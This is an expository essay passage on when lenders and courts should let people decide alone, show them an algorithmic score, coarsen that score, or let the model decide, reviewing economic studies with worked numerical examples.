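Amin and colleagues use correlation neglect to work out when people should decide alone, when they should see a score, and when the model should decide. They build on their result that a person's gain from seeing a score equals the score's marginal value to an ideal user minus a penalty for misusing it. For squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the ideal user's. In the contract example, the marginal value is zero because the score contains nothing new. The officer states a 64% chance of repayment instead of 37.5%, so the penalty is 0.072, and seeing the score raises her expected squared error from 0.234 to 0.306.

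Most scores are neither wholly new nor wholly redundant. Amin and colleagues therefore imagine a pool of many small, equally informative facts, some of which the person has and some of which the model has. Their overlap measure is

λ = facts that both have / facts that the model has.

If a model uses ten facts and the officer already has six of them, the overlap is 60%.

They apply this to estimating a number, such as the amount an applicant will repay. Let t be the information in general background knowledge, h the information in the officer's facts, and a the information in the model's, all measured as precision (one divided by the variance). The expected squared error is 1/(t + h) for the officer alone and 1/(t + a) for the model alone. For an officer who sees the model's estimate and ignores the overlap, it is

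1/T + 2λa/T², where T = t + h + a.

The first term is the error she would have if none of the facts overlapped. The second is the error that overlap adds, partly because she gets less new information from the model and partly because she counts shared facts twice.

The arrangement with the smallest of these three errors is best. The table gives the results when t and h are both 1, so a model with an information level of 1 is as good as the officer.

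| Overlap | Officer alone is best | Assisted officer is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Model below 1.55 | Model above 1.55 |
| 67% | Model below 0.68 | Model from 0.68 to 1.10 | Model above 1.10 |
| 85% | Model below 1 | Never | Model above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, even a weak model helps the officer, because more of its information is new than repeated. The assisted officer should decide until the model does better alone. When overlap is between one half and a higher limit, 75% in this example, a weak model does harm. As the model improves, the best arrangement therefore changes from the officer alone to the assisted officer and then to the model alone. Above the higher limit, showing the officer the score is never best, so the lender should rely on the unassisted officer until the model does better than she does, and then use the model alone.

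These sequences hold overlap constant as models improve. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that a better model draws more facts at random from the same pool, so the officer's facts make up a constant share of those it draws. But a lender that gives its model a new source of data, such as bank transactions, could raise or lower the overlap.

### What if people learn?

Amin and colleagues also assume that the officer never learns about the overlap, however long she works with the score. They leave learning to future work, although it matters a great deal to their conclusion that a sufficiently good model should eventually decide alone. If people learned to combine the two sources perfectly, the model alone could never do better than the assisted person.

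In the example above, an officer and a model that are equally good each have an expected error of 0.50 alone. At 45% overlap, learning to allow for the overlap lowers the assisted officer's error only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.42. At 85% overlap, it lowers the error from 0.52 to 0.48, so the officer does better with the score than without it only after learning to allow for the overlap.

Now suppose the model has twice as much information as the officer and overlap is 45%. The model alone has an error of 0.333, and an assisted officer who ignores the overlap has an error of 0.363. Perfect learning would lower her error to 0.331, barely below the model's. She can add little because the model already has 90% of her facts. So whether officers have soft information that no model can obtain may matter more to a lender than whether they learn to combine the sources perfectly.

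Real people don't seem to ignore overlap completely. Kong, Lyu and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends the theory to people who notice some of the overlap and give the AI too much or too little weight. They tested it on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from one of two older language models.

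| AI assistant | AI alone | Assisted workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers alone were right 61.2% of the time across both groups, so both assistants helped a lot. Only GPT-4o did detectably better alone than with a worker. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI just over a quarter of the weight it should get under Bayes' rule. The data ruled out the possibility that workers completely ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's, but could not show how much of it they noticed.

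If someone ignores overlap but otherwise gives a score full weight, a weak model can do harm once overlap exceeds 50%. At the lower weight Kong and colleagues measured, that limit rises to 86%. However, the model alone also outperforms the person using it at a much smaller information advantage. At 10% overlap, their formula implies that the model needs 1.9 times as much information as the person, rather than 5.9 times.

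The estimate of a quarter may exaggerate how much workers distrusted the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over repeated attempts. Workers never saw those attempts, so they couldn't have known from a single answer whether the AI got that question right 95% of the time or 60%. When Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that gave the AI the right weight, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with Llama. They suggest that workers could judge the weaker AI's reasoning, which the rule could not.

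Kong and colleagues also found that overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning. It was higher for Llama (13%) than for GPT-4o (7%), so replacing a model with a better one may change the overlap.

People can learn how accurate a model is if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the correct answer after every round adjusted their reliance on a language model within a few rounds. The paper notes that feedback this quick may be rare in practice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received no feedback while using AI advice to judge whether people in images were over 21, and the group as a whole showed no learning.

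*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) compares results across many experiments. People who saw the AI's explanations but not the outcomes did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, while people who saw both did 0.30 better. The second figure comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero, but the contrast suggests that feedback matters. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that only 6 of 124 studies gave people feedback on outcomes, which means much of the evidence on assisted people comes from people who had little chance to learn.

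Loan officers may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay, and they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Even good feedback on the model's accuracy would not be enough to correct double counting, because an officer could learn that the model is right 80% of the time without learning whether it tends to be wrong about the same applicants as she is.

### Working less hard

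So far we have assumed that the officer has the same information of her own whether or not she sees a score. In practice she has to gather that information by reading documents or phoning the applicant, and a good score gives her less reason to do so. Fatigue and pressure to meet targets can also reduce her effort, but they can do so even when she has no score.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employee and an AI who can each discover which project an organisation should choose. The AI succeeds with probability E, and the employee decides how hard to look. If the AI has the final say, her effort matters only when the AI fails. In the simplest version she therefore succeeds with probability 1 − E, and if she wants what the organisation wants, the chance that at least one of them finds the right project is

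E + (1 − E)².

This is 100% with no AI. It falls to 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, then rises to 84% when the AI succeeds 80% of the time and to 100% when the AI is perfect. The 100% without AI is unrealistic and follows from the cost of effort assumed in this version. But the example shows how a mediocre AI can make results worse even if nobody misinterprets its output.

This doesn't happen if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the employee's aims are so different from the organisation's that her effort is worth little to it. Athey and colleagues also find that employees work at least as hard when they have the final say, which is an argument for letting loan officers override a model. In some cases, an organisation does best with a less reliable AI. It might also choose one biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid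 them.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people work less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select the candidates who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which candidates were good. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with AI at one of three levels of quality, and told those with AI how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the remaining 32, which provide the main results.

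| AI accuracy | Recruiters followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent much longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, and made slightly better decisions. Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can make people less attentive and that firms may sometimes do better with a worse AI.

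The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Chance could easily explain the one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a measure that gave more credit for confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on that measure, but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the AI that was right 85% of the time would have done far better by always following it. They were right only 74% of the time, so they must have rejected many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. On this reading, their main problem was that they followed the AI too little, and paying more attention might not have helped. Recruiters with high-quality AI still did about two percentage points better than those with no AI, a difference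 that chance could explain. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, wrongly claims that they made worse decisions.

Collins also has doubts about the descriptions of the AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected their behaviour as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not appear if the experiment were repeated, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

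Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so even the time they spent is not clear evidence that good AI makes people careless. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were checking recommendations they had reason to doubt. The radiologists also took slightly longer when they saw a score.

A firm might have gained a percentage point of accuracy from its recruiters by replacing the 85% AI with the 75% one, but it would have gained about ten points by letting the 85% AI decide alone.

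## Does a coarse score leave more for the person to add?

Suppose a lender's model gives 100 applicants a 40% chance of repaying and another 100 an 80% chance. Both scores are calibrated, so 40 of the first group will repay and 80 of the second. All 200 applicants fall in the same band, and the loan officer sees only the band's average, 60%, for each of them.

If the lender uses only the band, it approves everyone and is right 120 times. An officer who can tell the two groups apart denies the first and approves the second, which gives 60 + 80 = 140 right decisions and raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. But the lender could have made 140 right decisions without her by applying a 50% cut-off to the exact score, so she adds no accuracy beyond what the exact score provides.

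Her skill is the same whether a researcher holds the band or the exact score fixed. Within a band, her judgement seems to add a lot of information, because the applicants she favours repay twice as often as those she doubts. Among applicants with the same exact score, her judgement does not predict repayment.

A real officer would sort the applicants less reliably. If she puts 90 of each hundred in the right group, 76 of the applicants she favours repay and 56 of those she doubts default, so following her gives 132 right decisions out of 200. In a study that compared her with the band, she would appear to add six percentage points of accuracy, although the lender would do four points better by using the exact score without her. If she puts only 75 of each hundred in the right group, half of the applicants she doubts repay, and following her is no better than using the band alone.

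Coarsening a score makes a person look more useful when she can recover the missing detail, but less useful when she needs that detail to know where her own view matters. As an example of the second case, suppose a band with a score of 71% contains 100 applicants with an exact score of 90% and 100 with an exact score of 52%. The officer likes half of each group. In the first group, her opinion doesn't help predict who repays, but in the second, 31 of the 50 people she likes repay, compared with 21 of the other 50. If she sees only the band, the people she likes repay 76% of the time and the rest 66%, so the best policy is to approve everybody. If she sees the exact score, she can deny the 50 weaker applicants in the second group and make eight more correct decisions.

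### Lenders who saw only a grade

Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other, once showed lenders a coarse score but not the exact one. In *Screening Peers Softly*, Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016) obtained both scores and studied 194,033 loan requests from February 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 17,212 of them.

Each loan request showed which of seven credit grades the borrower had. Most grades covered 40 points of a credit score that neither lenders nor borrowers could see. Lenders also saw financial details, such as income and overdue debts, and any text or picture the borrower chose to add. They bid against each other to fund part of the loan, and the bidding set the interest rate, so the rate measures the lenders' collective view of the borrower.

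Borrowers at the top of a grade paid lower rates on average than those at the bottom, which would not have happened if lenders had known nothing beyond the grade. Iyer and colleagues compared the fall in rates within grades with the total fall, including the jumps between grades, and estimated that lenders inferred about a third of the difference in exact scores within a grade. This saved a borrower at the top of a typical grade 1.37 percentage points of interest. The estimate falls to about a quarter without the top grade, which left more to infer because it covered 140 points instead of 40.

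Lenders could not have recovered the whole difference, because the listings didn't contain all the data behind the credit score. The best possible use of the recorded details would have recovered 42% of it. Lenders recovered 29% from those details, or about 69% of what was possible. The rest of the third they recovered came from pictures and text, though chance could explain that part.

Almost all of this recovery came from ordinary financial data, such as the number of overdue accounts, recent applications for credit, and debt relative to income. Lenders also learned something from the highest interest rate a borrower was willing to pay. Safe borrowers can usually get credit elsewhere, so they lose less if they name a low rate and nobody funds the loan. But lenders' responses to some other details, such as membership of a borrowers' group, led them away from the exact score. This cancelled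 most of the benefit, unless those responses reflected something about the borrower that the credit score misses.

The lenders predicted default better than the exact credit score did, so they did more than the officer with the 60% band, who reconstructs part of a number that a computer already has. In pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the defaulter had the higher interest rate 68.2% of the time, but the lower credit score only 62.5% of the time. Since chance is 50%, Iyer and colleagues describe the lenders as 45% more accurate (18.2 points above chance instead of 12.5). Using the credit score more flexibly hardly improved its predictions.

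A model that combines the score with all the standard financial data is a harder test than the exact score alone. Iyer and colleagues fitted one using half of the loans and tested it on the other half. The table gives the percentage of such pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Grade | Exact credit score | Lenders' interest rate | Model with all standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520–559 | 51.4 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
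| 560–599 | 51.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| 600–639 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| 640–679 | 51.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| 680–719 | 53.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| 720–759 | 51.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 760–900 | 59.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| All loans | 62.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

Within a 40-point grade, the exact score predicted default barely better than a coin toss. Prosper's grades therefore lost little useful information, and most of what lenders added to the grade came from other facts about the borrower. The model could use most of those facts too, and it did better than the lenders overall, though in the two highest grades the difference could have been due to chance.

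The model had one advantage over the lenders, because it learned from loans made in the same months as those it predicted. When Iyer and colleagues trained it on the earlier loans and tested it on the later ones, the lenders achieved 93% of the model's accuracy above chance, up from 87%.

Iyer and colleagues looked for information that lenders had and the model lacked. They took the part of the interest rate that no recorded detail could explain, which should reflect pictures and text. It ranked about 54% of pairs correctly. This may be soft information, but it may also include recorded facts that lenders combined in ways the researchers' formula missed. The formula used the grade and not the exact score, so part of the 54% could also come from information about the exact score that lenders found in the text.

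The default figures cover only loans that lenders chose to fund. Lenders funded 1.8% of requests in the lowest grade and 30.9% in the highest. Iyer and colleagues see no reason why this would distort the comparison between methods, but a score can look worse than it is when outcomes are known only for the people who were selected. The lenders' lead over the exact score may therefore be smaller than 5.7 points among everyone who requested a loan.

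The lenders also had an advantage over a bank, where one officer usually reads each file. A typical funded loan attracted bids from 115 people, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out.

### When Moody's added detail

Professional investors, who have far more money at stake, also fail to recover all the information that a coarse rating leaves out. Moody's, an American agency that rates bonds by their risk of default, made its ratings finer on April 26, 1982, for the first time in 73 years (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999, *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*). It split most of its letter grades into three, so a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3.

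Moody's did this for all bonds at once and without warning, when nothing had changed at the companies themselves. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that the new labels moved prices, which suggests that investors had not already worked out which A-rated bonds were the safest. When a company's new rating was better than expected, its bonds rose in value and its shares fell, while the total value of the company stayed the same. Prices should respond this way to news that a company is safer but no more profitable, because its lenders are more likely to get their money back and any gain to them comes at the shareholders' expense. Option prices also implied that investors now expected the company's shares to fluctuate less.

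As at Prosper, investors had worked out some, but not all, of the detail hidden by the old grades. In *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, Tang (2009) found that the interest rates companies paid before the change partly predicted whether Moody's would place them higher or lower within their old grade. But after the change, borrowing costs still fell for companies that Moody's placed higher, relative to those it placed lower. The companies placed higher then borrowed and invested more.

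*The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) explains a weakness in this interpretation. Regulations and investment funds' own rules often limit investors to bonds with certain ratings. A bond that Moody's newly marks as the weakest in its grade is closer to a downgrade that would force some investors to sell, so its price could fall even if everybody already knew how risky it was.

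Bernstein and colleagues therefore studied Moody's first ratings, of railroad bonds in 1909, when no such rules existed. When a bond's rating was worse than its market price had implied, its yield rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. Yet the ratings could mostly be reproduced from company accounts that anyone could buy, some of them from Moody himself. Either investors had not made full use of facts they already had, or they gave Moody's opinion more weight than it deserved. If the first explanation is right, an officer who has all the documents needed to reconstruct an exact score may still not reconstruct it.

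Moody's 1982 change is evidence only about whether readers of a coarse rating can fill in the information it leaves out. It doesn't compare people with a model, because Moody's ratings rest on analysts' judgement.

### Managers who adjust a rating by notches

Banks that lend to companies often let a manager adjust a model's rating by one or more steps, called notches. The adjustment seems to reflect information the manager has that isn't in the model. One way to test this is to ask whether a more detailed model could have produced the same adjustment.

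Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied this using 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank. A formula called a scorecard adds up points for each customer's characteristics and converts the total into a rating from 1 (safest) to 15. A manager then reviews the customer and sets the final rating. Managers changed 45% of the scorecard's ratings, and 62% of those changes were to a riskier rating.

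The researchers trained several models to predict the manager's final rating. The best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used the scorecard rating, the company's accounts, its industry, and the bank's written grades, such as the one for management quality. Its predictions matched the manager's rating 95.9% of the time, compared with 55% for the scorecard rating. Even if all its errors were on ratings that managers had changed, it would still have predicted more than 90% of those changed ratings exactly. When it wasn't given the scorecard rating, it matched 94.6% of the managers' ratings.

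Some of the model's inputs were human judgements, such as the grade someone at the bank gave each company's management. But when the model already had the scorecard and the accounts, adding all the written grades, the industry and other categories raised its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. These figures suggest that managers' adjustments reflect little soft information that the bank could not have put into a formula.

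However, the figures are probably too good. The bank rated the average customer more than eight times, and some customers over 50 times. Harding and Vasconcelos tested the model on ratings it had not been trained on, but they don't mention keeping each customer's ratings all in the training data or all in the test data. If a customer's ratings were in both, the model could identify the customer from its accounts and repeat a rating from the training data. It might do considerably worse on customers new to the bank.

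A more basic limit is that the study predicts what managers chose, not which companies defaulted. A model that copies managers would reproduce their mistakes as well as their insights, so we can't tell from it whether their adjustments improved on the scorecard. The data contain only 359 defaults, partly because banks often renegotiate commercial loans before they fail.

The managers may also have been recovering detail that the bank's formula had discarded. The scorecard converts a point total into a rating. More than a third of the ratings, 13,149, were a 9, and managers raised 3,133 of these to 10 or 11 and lowered 1,304 to 7 or 8. Some of the customers whose ratings they changed may have been close to the edge of the band. In that case the manager did what the officer did with the band of 60%, and the bank could have got the same result by using the point total. This can't be tested with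 the study's data, which include only the ratings.

The adjustments that the model failed to predict may reflect knowledge that only the manager has, or they may be inconsistency. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that a small number of managers account for many of them. They found 14 managers out of 328 whose ratings were significantly harder to predict at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 16. Managers became more predictable over the years, either because the scorecard had improved or because they had come to rely on it more. A model fitted separately to each year's ratings matched 91.2% of them in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018.

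### Choosing the benchmark

To find out whether a person has information of her own, researchers should test her judgement against the finest score available, even if she saw only a band when she decided. In the regression test for residual information, they should enter the exact score rather than the band. If the score omits recorded facts or uses them badly, they should instead test her judgement against a new model fitted to the records, like the one Iyer and colleagues built, or compare people with identical records. In their study of LendingClub, Woo and colleagues did not have even the algorithm's original rate as a benchmark.

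A finer score should replace a coarser one as the benchmark only if it predicts better on new cases, preferably later ones. A model with enough detail will fit patterns that exist only in the loans used to build it, and an officer could then look good just by ignoring those patterns.

The comparison with the band still matters to a lender that can't get anything finer. Someone who buys only a letter grade from a rating agency benefits from an analyst who can tell strong bonds from weak ones within that grade, even if the agency has the same detail in its files. But a lender that owns the model already has the exact score and can use it at almost no cost. It may still want to show its officers a band, since people can misuse an exact score. If it shows them a band, it should store the exact score with each application on the day of the decision, because a later version of the model may give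 the same applicant a different score.

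## How can a coarser score lead to better decisions?

Someone who uses information correctly never does worse by having more of it. A loan officer who sees an exact score can work out which band it falls in and ignore the extra detail, so she can make every decision the band would have allowed, and perhaps some better ones. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1951. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states it, a calibrated set of probabilities is at least as good as another for any decision-maker if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which means replacing one probability with several that average to the same figure. For example, instead of showing 75% for all 200 applicants in a group, a lender might show 60% for half of them and 90% for the rest.

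But people often use scores incorrectly, and then a coarser score can help. Suppose a lender has three groups of 100 applicants, with calibrated repayment scores of 30%, 60% and 90%. The lender considers all wrong decisions equally bad, so it wants to approve anyone more likely than not to repay. Its loan officer is too cautious and approves only applicants who score above 70%.

| What the officer sees | Whom she approves | Right decisions |
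|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | The 90% group | 70 + 40 + 90 = 200 |
| Above or below 50% | The 60% and 90% groups | 70 + 60 + 90 = 220 |
| Above or below 70% | The 90% group | 70 + 40 + 90 = 200 |

With a cut-off at 50%, the upper band averages 75%, which is high enough for the officer to approve all 200 people in it. That average is accurate, since 150 of them do repay, but she can no longer pick out the 60% group and wrongly deny it. With a cut-off at 70%, that group falls into the lower band, which averages 45%, and she denies it as before.

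The two-way signal has a drawback if the officer knows something about the middle group. Suppose she likes 50 of its members, of whom 40 repay, and doubts the other 50, of whom 20 repay. With exact scores, she approves the first 50 and denies the second, and makes 70 + 70 + 90 = 230 right decisions. With the two-way signal, she can't tell who is in the middle group. If she follows the signal, she makes 220 right decisions, 10 fewer.

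She may do much worse if she keeps using her own view. Suppose she also likes half of the 90% group, where her view doesn't predict who repays. Across the upper band, 85% of the people she likes repay, and 65% of the people she doubts do. Since 65% is below her bar, she denies all 100 people she doubts and is right only 190 times.

The two-way signal helps the cautious officer only because her caution is a mistake. If a repaid loan earned the lender 3 units and a default cost it 7, lending would be profitable only when the chance of repayment was above 70%, and she would be right to deny the middle group. The signal would then lead her to approve that group, at a loss of 100 units.

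In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) gives a general condition under which coarsening can fully correct a person's bias. The categories must be "safe", meaning the person takes the right action despite her bias, and "lossless", meaning they keep everything of value in the original information. The cut-off at 50% meets both requirements for the first officer, but it isn't lossless for the officer who can sort the middle group. Braghieri also shows that bias is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable.

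### Whom a two-way signal sways

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, the lender first announces how it will turn scores into messages. An officer then forms her own view from the application and receives a message about the score. She may misuse the score in almost any way, as long as a better score or application never lowers her opinion of the applicant and her opinion changes smoothly as the score or application improves.

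After each message, she therefore approves the applicants whose applications impress her enough, and the better the message, the less they need to impress her. Suppose she marks applications out of 10. If the score is above the lender's cut-off, she approves anyone with a mark of 4 or more, and if it is below, she approves only those with 8 or more. The message therefore decides the outcome only for applicants she marks at least 4 but below 8.

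Dreyfuss and Hoong first suppose that the lender knows the officer's view of each applicant. They prove that if the officer misuses the score, the best display is a two-way signal with a well-chosen cut-off, which does strictly better than the exact score. Two messages are enough because she has only two decisions to choose from. The lender can group the scores at which she would decide wrongly with scores at which she would decide correctly.

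How much of an officer's error a coarser score corrects depends on whether she gives the score too much weight or too little. For example, without a score she might deny an applicant whom she ought to approve if the score is at least 50%. If she gives the score too much weight, she might already approve at 40%. Telling her only whether the score is at least 50% corrects this error completely, because learning that it is below 50% can only make her more doubtful about someone she was going to deny anyway.

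An officer who gives the score too little weight is harder to correct, because the message "above 50%" has to change her mind. If she is only mildly sceptical, the high scores in the band are enough to persuade her. If she is very sceptical, the lender has to raise the cut-off until the upper band looks good enough to her, and she then denies some applicants she should have approved. For example, if an officer approves only above 80%, a cut-off at 50% fails because the upper band averages 75%. She would deny all 300 applicants and be right about only 120 of them.

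### One cut-off for every applicant

A lender rarely knows what an officer thinks of an applicant before she decides. Asking her every time would be slow, and her answers might be unreliable. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore look for a single cut-off to use for everyone. They find that the best one is roughly the cut-off the model would use if it decided alone, which is 50% when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

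Suppose the lender raises the cut-off from 50% to 55%. Applicants who score between the two now get the worse message, and an officer who follows it denies them, even though more than half would have repaid. Lowering the cut-off to 45% also makes her decisions worse, because she then approves people who will probably default.

This reasoning leaves out a second effect. Moving the cut-off also changes what both messages mean, and so changes which applicants the officer lets the signal decide. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that this effect is small under two conditions. First, a small change in the cut-off must affect whether she follows the signal for only a few applicants. Second, the applicants for whom she follows it must be typical of all applicants with the same score. If ε measures how far the conditions are from holding exactly, then

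|best cut-off − model's own cut-off| ≤ C × ε

for some constant C.

Either condition can fail. Suppose the lender has two officers, one who approves only above 70% and one who approves only above 80%, and each decides on 300 applicants like those in the example. With a cut-off at 50%, the first is right 220 times and the second 120 times, or 340 in total. With a cut-off at 70%, each is right 200 times, or 400 in total. The higher cut-off is better because the second officer follows the signal only when the cut-off is 70%.

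The second condition fails if the officer overrules the signal mostly in one direction. Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 48%. The officer has heard something bad about 20 of them and denies them whatever the signal shows. Only 4 of those 20 would have repaid. She follows the signal for the other 80, of whom 44 would repay. With a cut-off at 50%, she denies all 100 and is right 52 times. With a cut-off at 45%, she approves the 80 and denies the 20, and is right 44 + 16 = 60 times. The lender should set its cut-off below the model's own, because the officer is already removing some of the worst applicants.

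Dreyfuss and Hoong expect both conditions to hold in many real settings. Few officers would react differently to a cut-off of 52% than to one of 50%, and those who ignore the signal probably include people with extreme views in both directions. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's simulations, the best cut-off was usually at or near the model's own cut-off across a wide range of biases.

However, this result only compares two-way signals with one another. When the lender doesn't know the officer's view, the model leaves open whether the best two-way signal beats the exact score.

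An officer who treats the score as independent of her own view, when both rest on the same facts, could do better with either. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and 75% of those with scores above 50%. The officer has no information that the model lacks, so she should simply follow the score. Instead she multiplies its odds by her own:

| Her own estimate | Score | Her estimate with the exact score | Her estimate with "above 50%" |
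|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60% | 43%, so she denies | 60%, so she approves |
| 10% | 95% | 68%, so she approves | 25%, so she denies |

She should approve both applicants. The two-way signal corrects her mistake with the first but creates a new one with the second, because "above 50%" is weaker evidence than 95% and doesn't overcome her doubts. When the officer and the model use the same facts, they should rarely disagree as sharply as they do about the second applicant, so the gains may well outweigh the losses. But Dreyfuss and Hoong treat this as an empirical question and tested it on loan specialists.

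### Measuring accuracy at each score

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how often people are right at each score and use the results to choose what to show them, without modelling how they think. V(x) is the probability that a person decides correctly when she sees a calibrated score of x. The model alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At a score of 60%, for instance, it approves and is right 60% of the time.

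The main assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, however the lender arrived at it. An officer who sees a band with an average of 75% should then be right as often as one who sees an exact score of 75%. If so, researchers can use data on exact scores alone to predict how any set of bands would perform.

For the officer who approves only above 70%, V(60%) is 40% and V(90%) is 90%. She is right 65% of the time on average if she sees exact scores for the upper two groups, but V(75%), or 75%, of the time if she sees only the band.

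Exact scores are better if V is convex, which means the curve never rises above a straight line between any two of its points. Suppose another officer is right 70% of the time at a score of 60%, 77% at 75%, and 92% at 90%. She averages 81% accuracy with exact scores for the two groups, compared with 77% with the band. If V is nearly straight over a range of scores, replacing that range with a band makes little difference.

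The lender also has to compare V(x) with max(x, 1 − x), the model's accuracy when it decides alone. Where V(x) is lower, the model should decide alone. At a score of 60%, the cautious officer is right 40% of the time and the model is right 60%. If the lender let the model decide for that group, it would make 220 right decisions without hiding anything from the officer.

If V is convex but falls below the model's accuracy at some scores, the best policy is to let the model decide at those scores and show people the exact score everywhere else. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated a V of about this shape in their fact-checking experiment.

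With other curves, hiding part of the score improves decisions. People might work hard on a case when they see 50%, but much less hard when they see 35% or 65%. Suppose they are right 75% of the time at 50% and only 68% of the time at the other two scores. If 35% and 65% are equally common, they average 50%. Showing 50% for both then keeps people working hard and raises their accuracy on those cases from 68% to 75%.

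People may also distrust very high scores. Suppose they are right 76% of the time when shown a score of 80%, 82% at 90%, and 84% at 100%. If scores of 80% and 100% are equally common, people shown the exact scores will be right 80% of the time, while people shown the average of 90% for both will be right 82% of the time. Letting the model decide would be more accurate still, at 90%.

When the model decides some cases, the person learns something about the rest. If the lender automates the 30% and 90% groups, every application that reaches the officer has a score of 60%. If she can sort that group, the lender would get 230 right decisions without showing her any scores. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky take this into account, and point out that earlier proposals for dividing cases, including the one based on the radiology experiment, did not.

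### When V(x) gives the wrong answer

The assumption behind V(x) holds if a person uses information correctly and their own information is independent of the score, given the outcome. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show that it can also hold if people put in less effort when the score indicates high confidence, or if they consistently give the score too little weight.

V usually doesn't have a single value for each score when the person and the model share information. The officer who could sort a 60% band into its 40% and 80% groups was right about 70% of the people in it. If every applicant instead had an exact score of 60%, she would have nothing to sort and would be right 60% of the time, so V(60%) differs between the two cases.

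This makes bands look worse than they are. The officer is right 60% of the time when the exact score is 40% and 80% of the time when it is 80%, an average of 70%. With the band, her accuracy would stay at 70% because she can recover the missing detail herself, but a lender using V would predict a fall to 60%.

People might also respond differently to "likely to repay" and "75%", even if both describe the same band. Partly to avoid this problem, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky showed people only percentages in their experiment. Their method would therefore need further testing before a lender used it to choose between coloured labels and numbers.

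They also consider a weaker assumption, that accuracy depends on the whole mix of scores a message could stand for, not only on their average. The lender would then need to know how accurate people are for every possible mix, far more than it could measure. Showing exact scores is still best if accuracy is convex in this broader sense.

### Saying nothing about doubtful cases

People can understand a score perfectly and still follow it too closely. When a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge may face more criticism if the algorithm had advised against release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for being wrong after departing from the advice.

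Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, c₂ the cost of releasing someone who does not, and Δ the extra cost of a bad release against advice. After a recommendation to detain, the judge releases a defendant only if the risk is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If the first two costs are equal and there is no extra cost, this threshold is one half. If Δ is as large as each of the others, it falls to one third. A judge who has considered everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk at 40% will then detain a defendant who should go free, which wastes whatever she learned in the courtroom. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, any recommendation is worse than none.

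One remedy is to recommend detention less often. Another is to let the algorithm return "don't know", which puts no pressure on the judge. With "don't know" as a third option, there is always some way of giving recommendations that does at least as well as both the judge alone and the model alone. The proof assumes that, apart from the pressure to follow recommendations, the judge uses information correctly, so it doesn't cover people who misread scores.

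An exact score can pressure a judge to detain if she treats a high number as advice to do so. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores near the middle. Those scores are little help in choosing the right decision, so the judge loses little information and can use her own knowledge freely.

They illustrate this with a judge and a model that have independent and equally useful information, and a defendant's risk is the average of what the two indicate. The table shows the results when the two ordinary costs and the extra cost are all equal.

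| What the judge sees | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| No score | 37.5% |
| Exact score | 34.9% |
| Exact score, but nothing between about 40% and 60% | 34.0% |
| Exact score, with no extra cost for departing from it | 33.3% |

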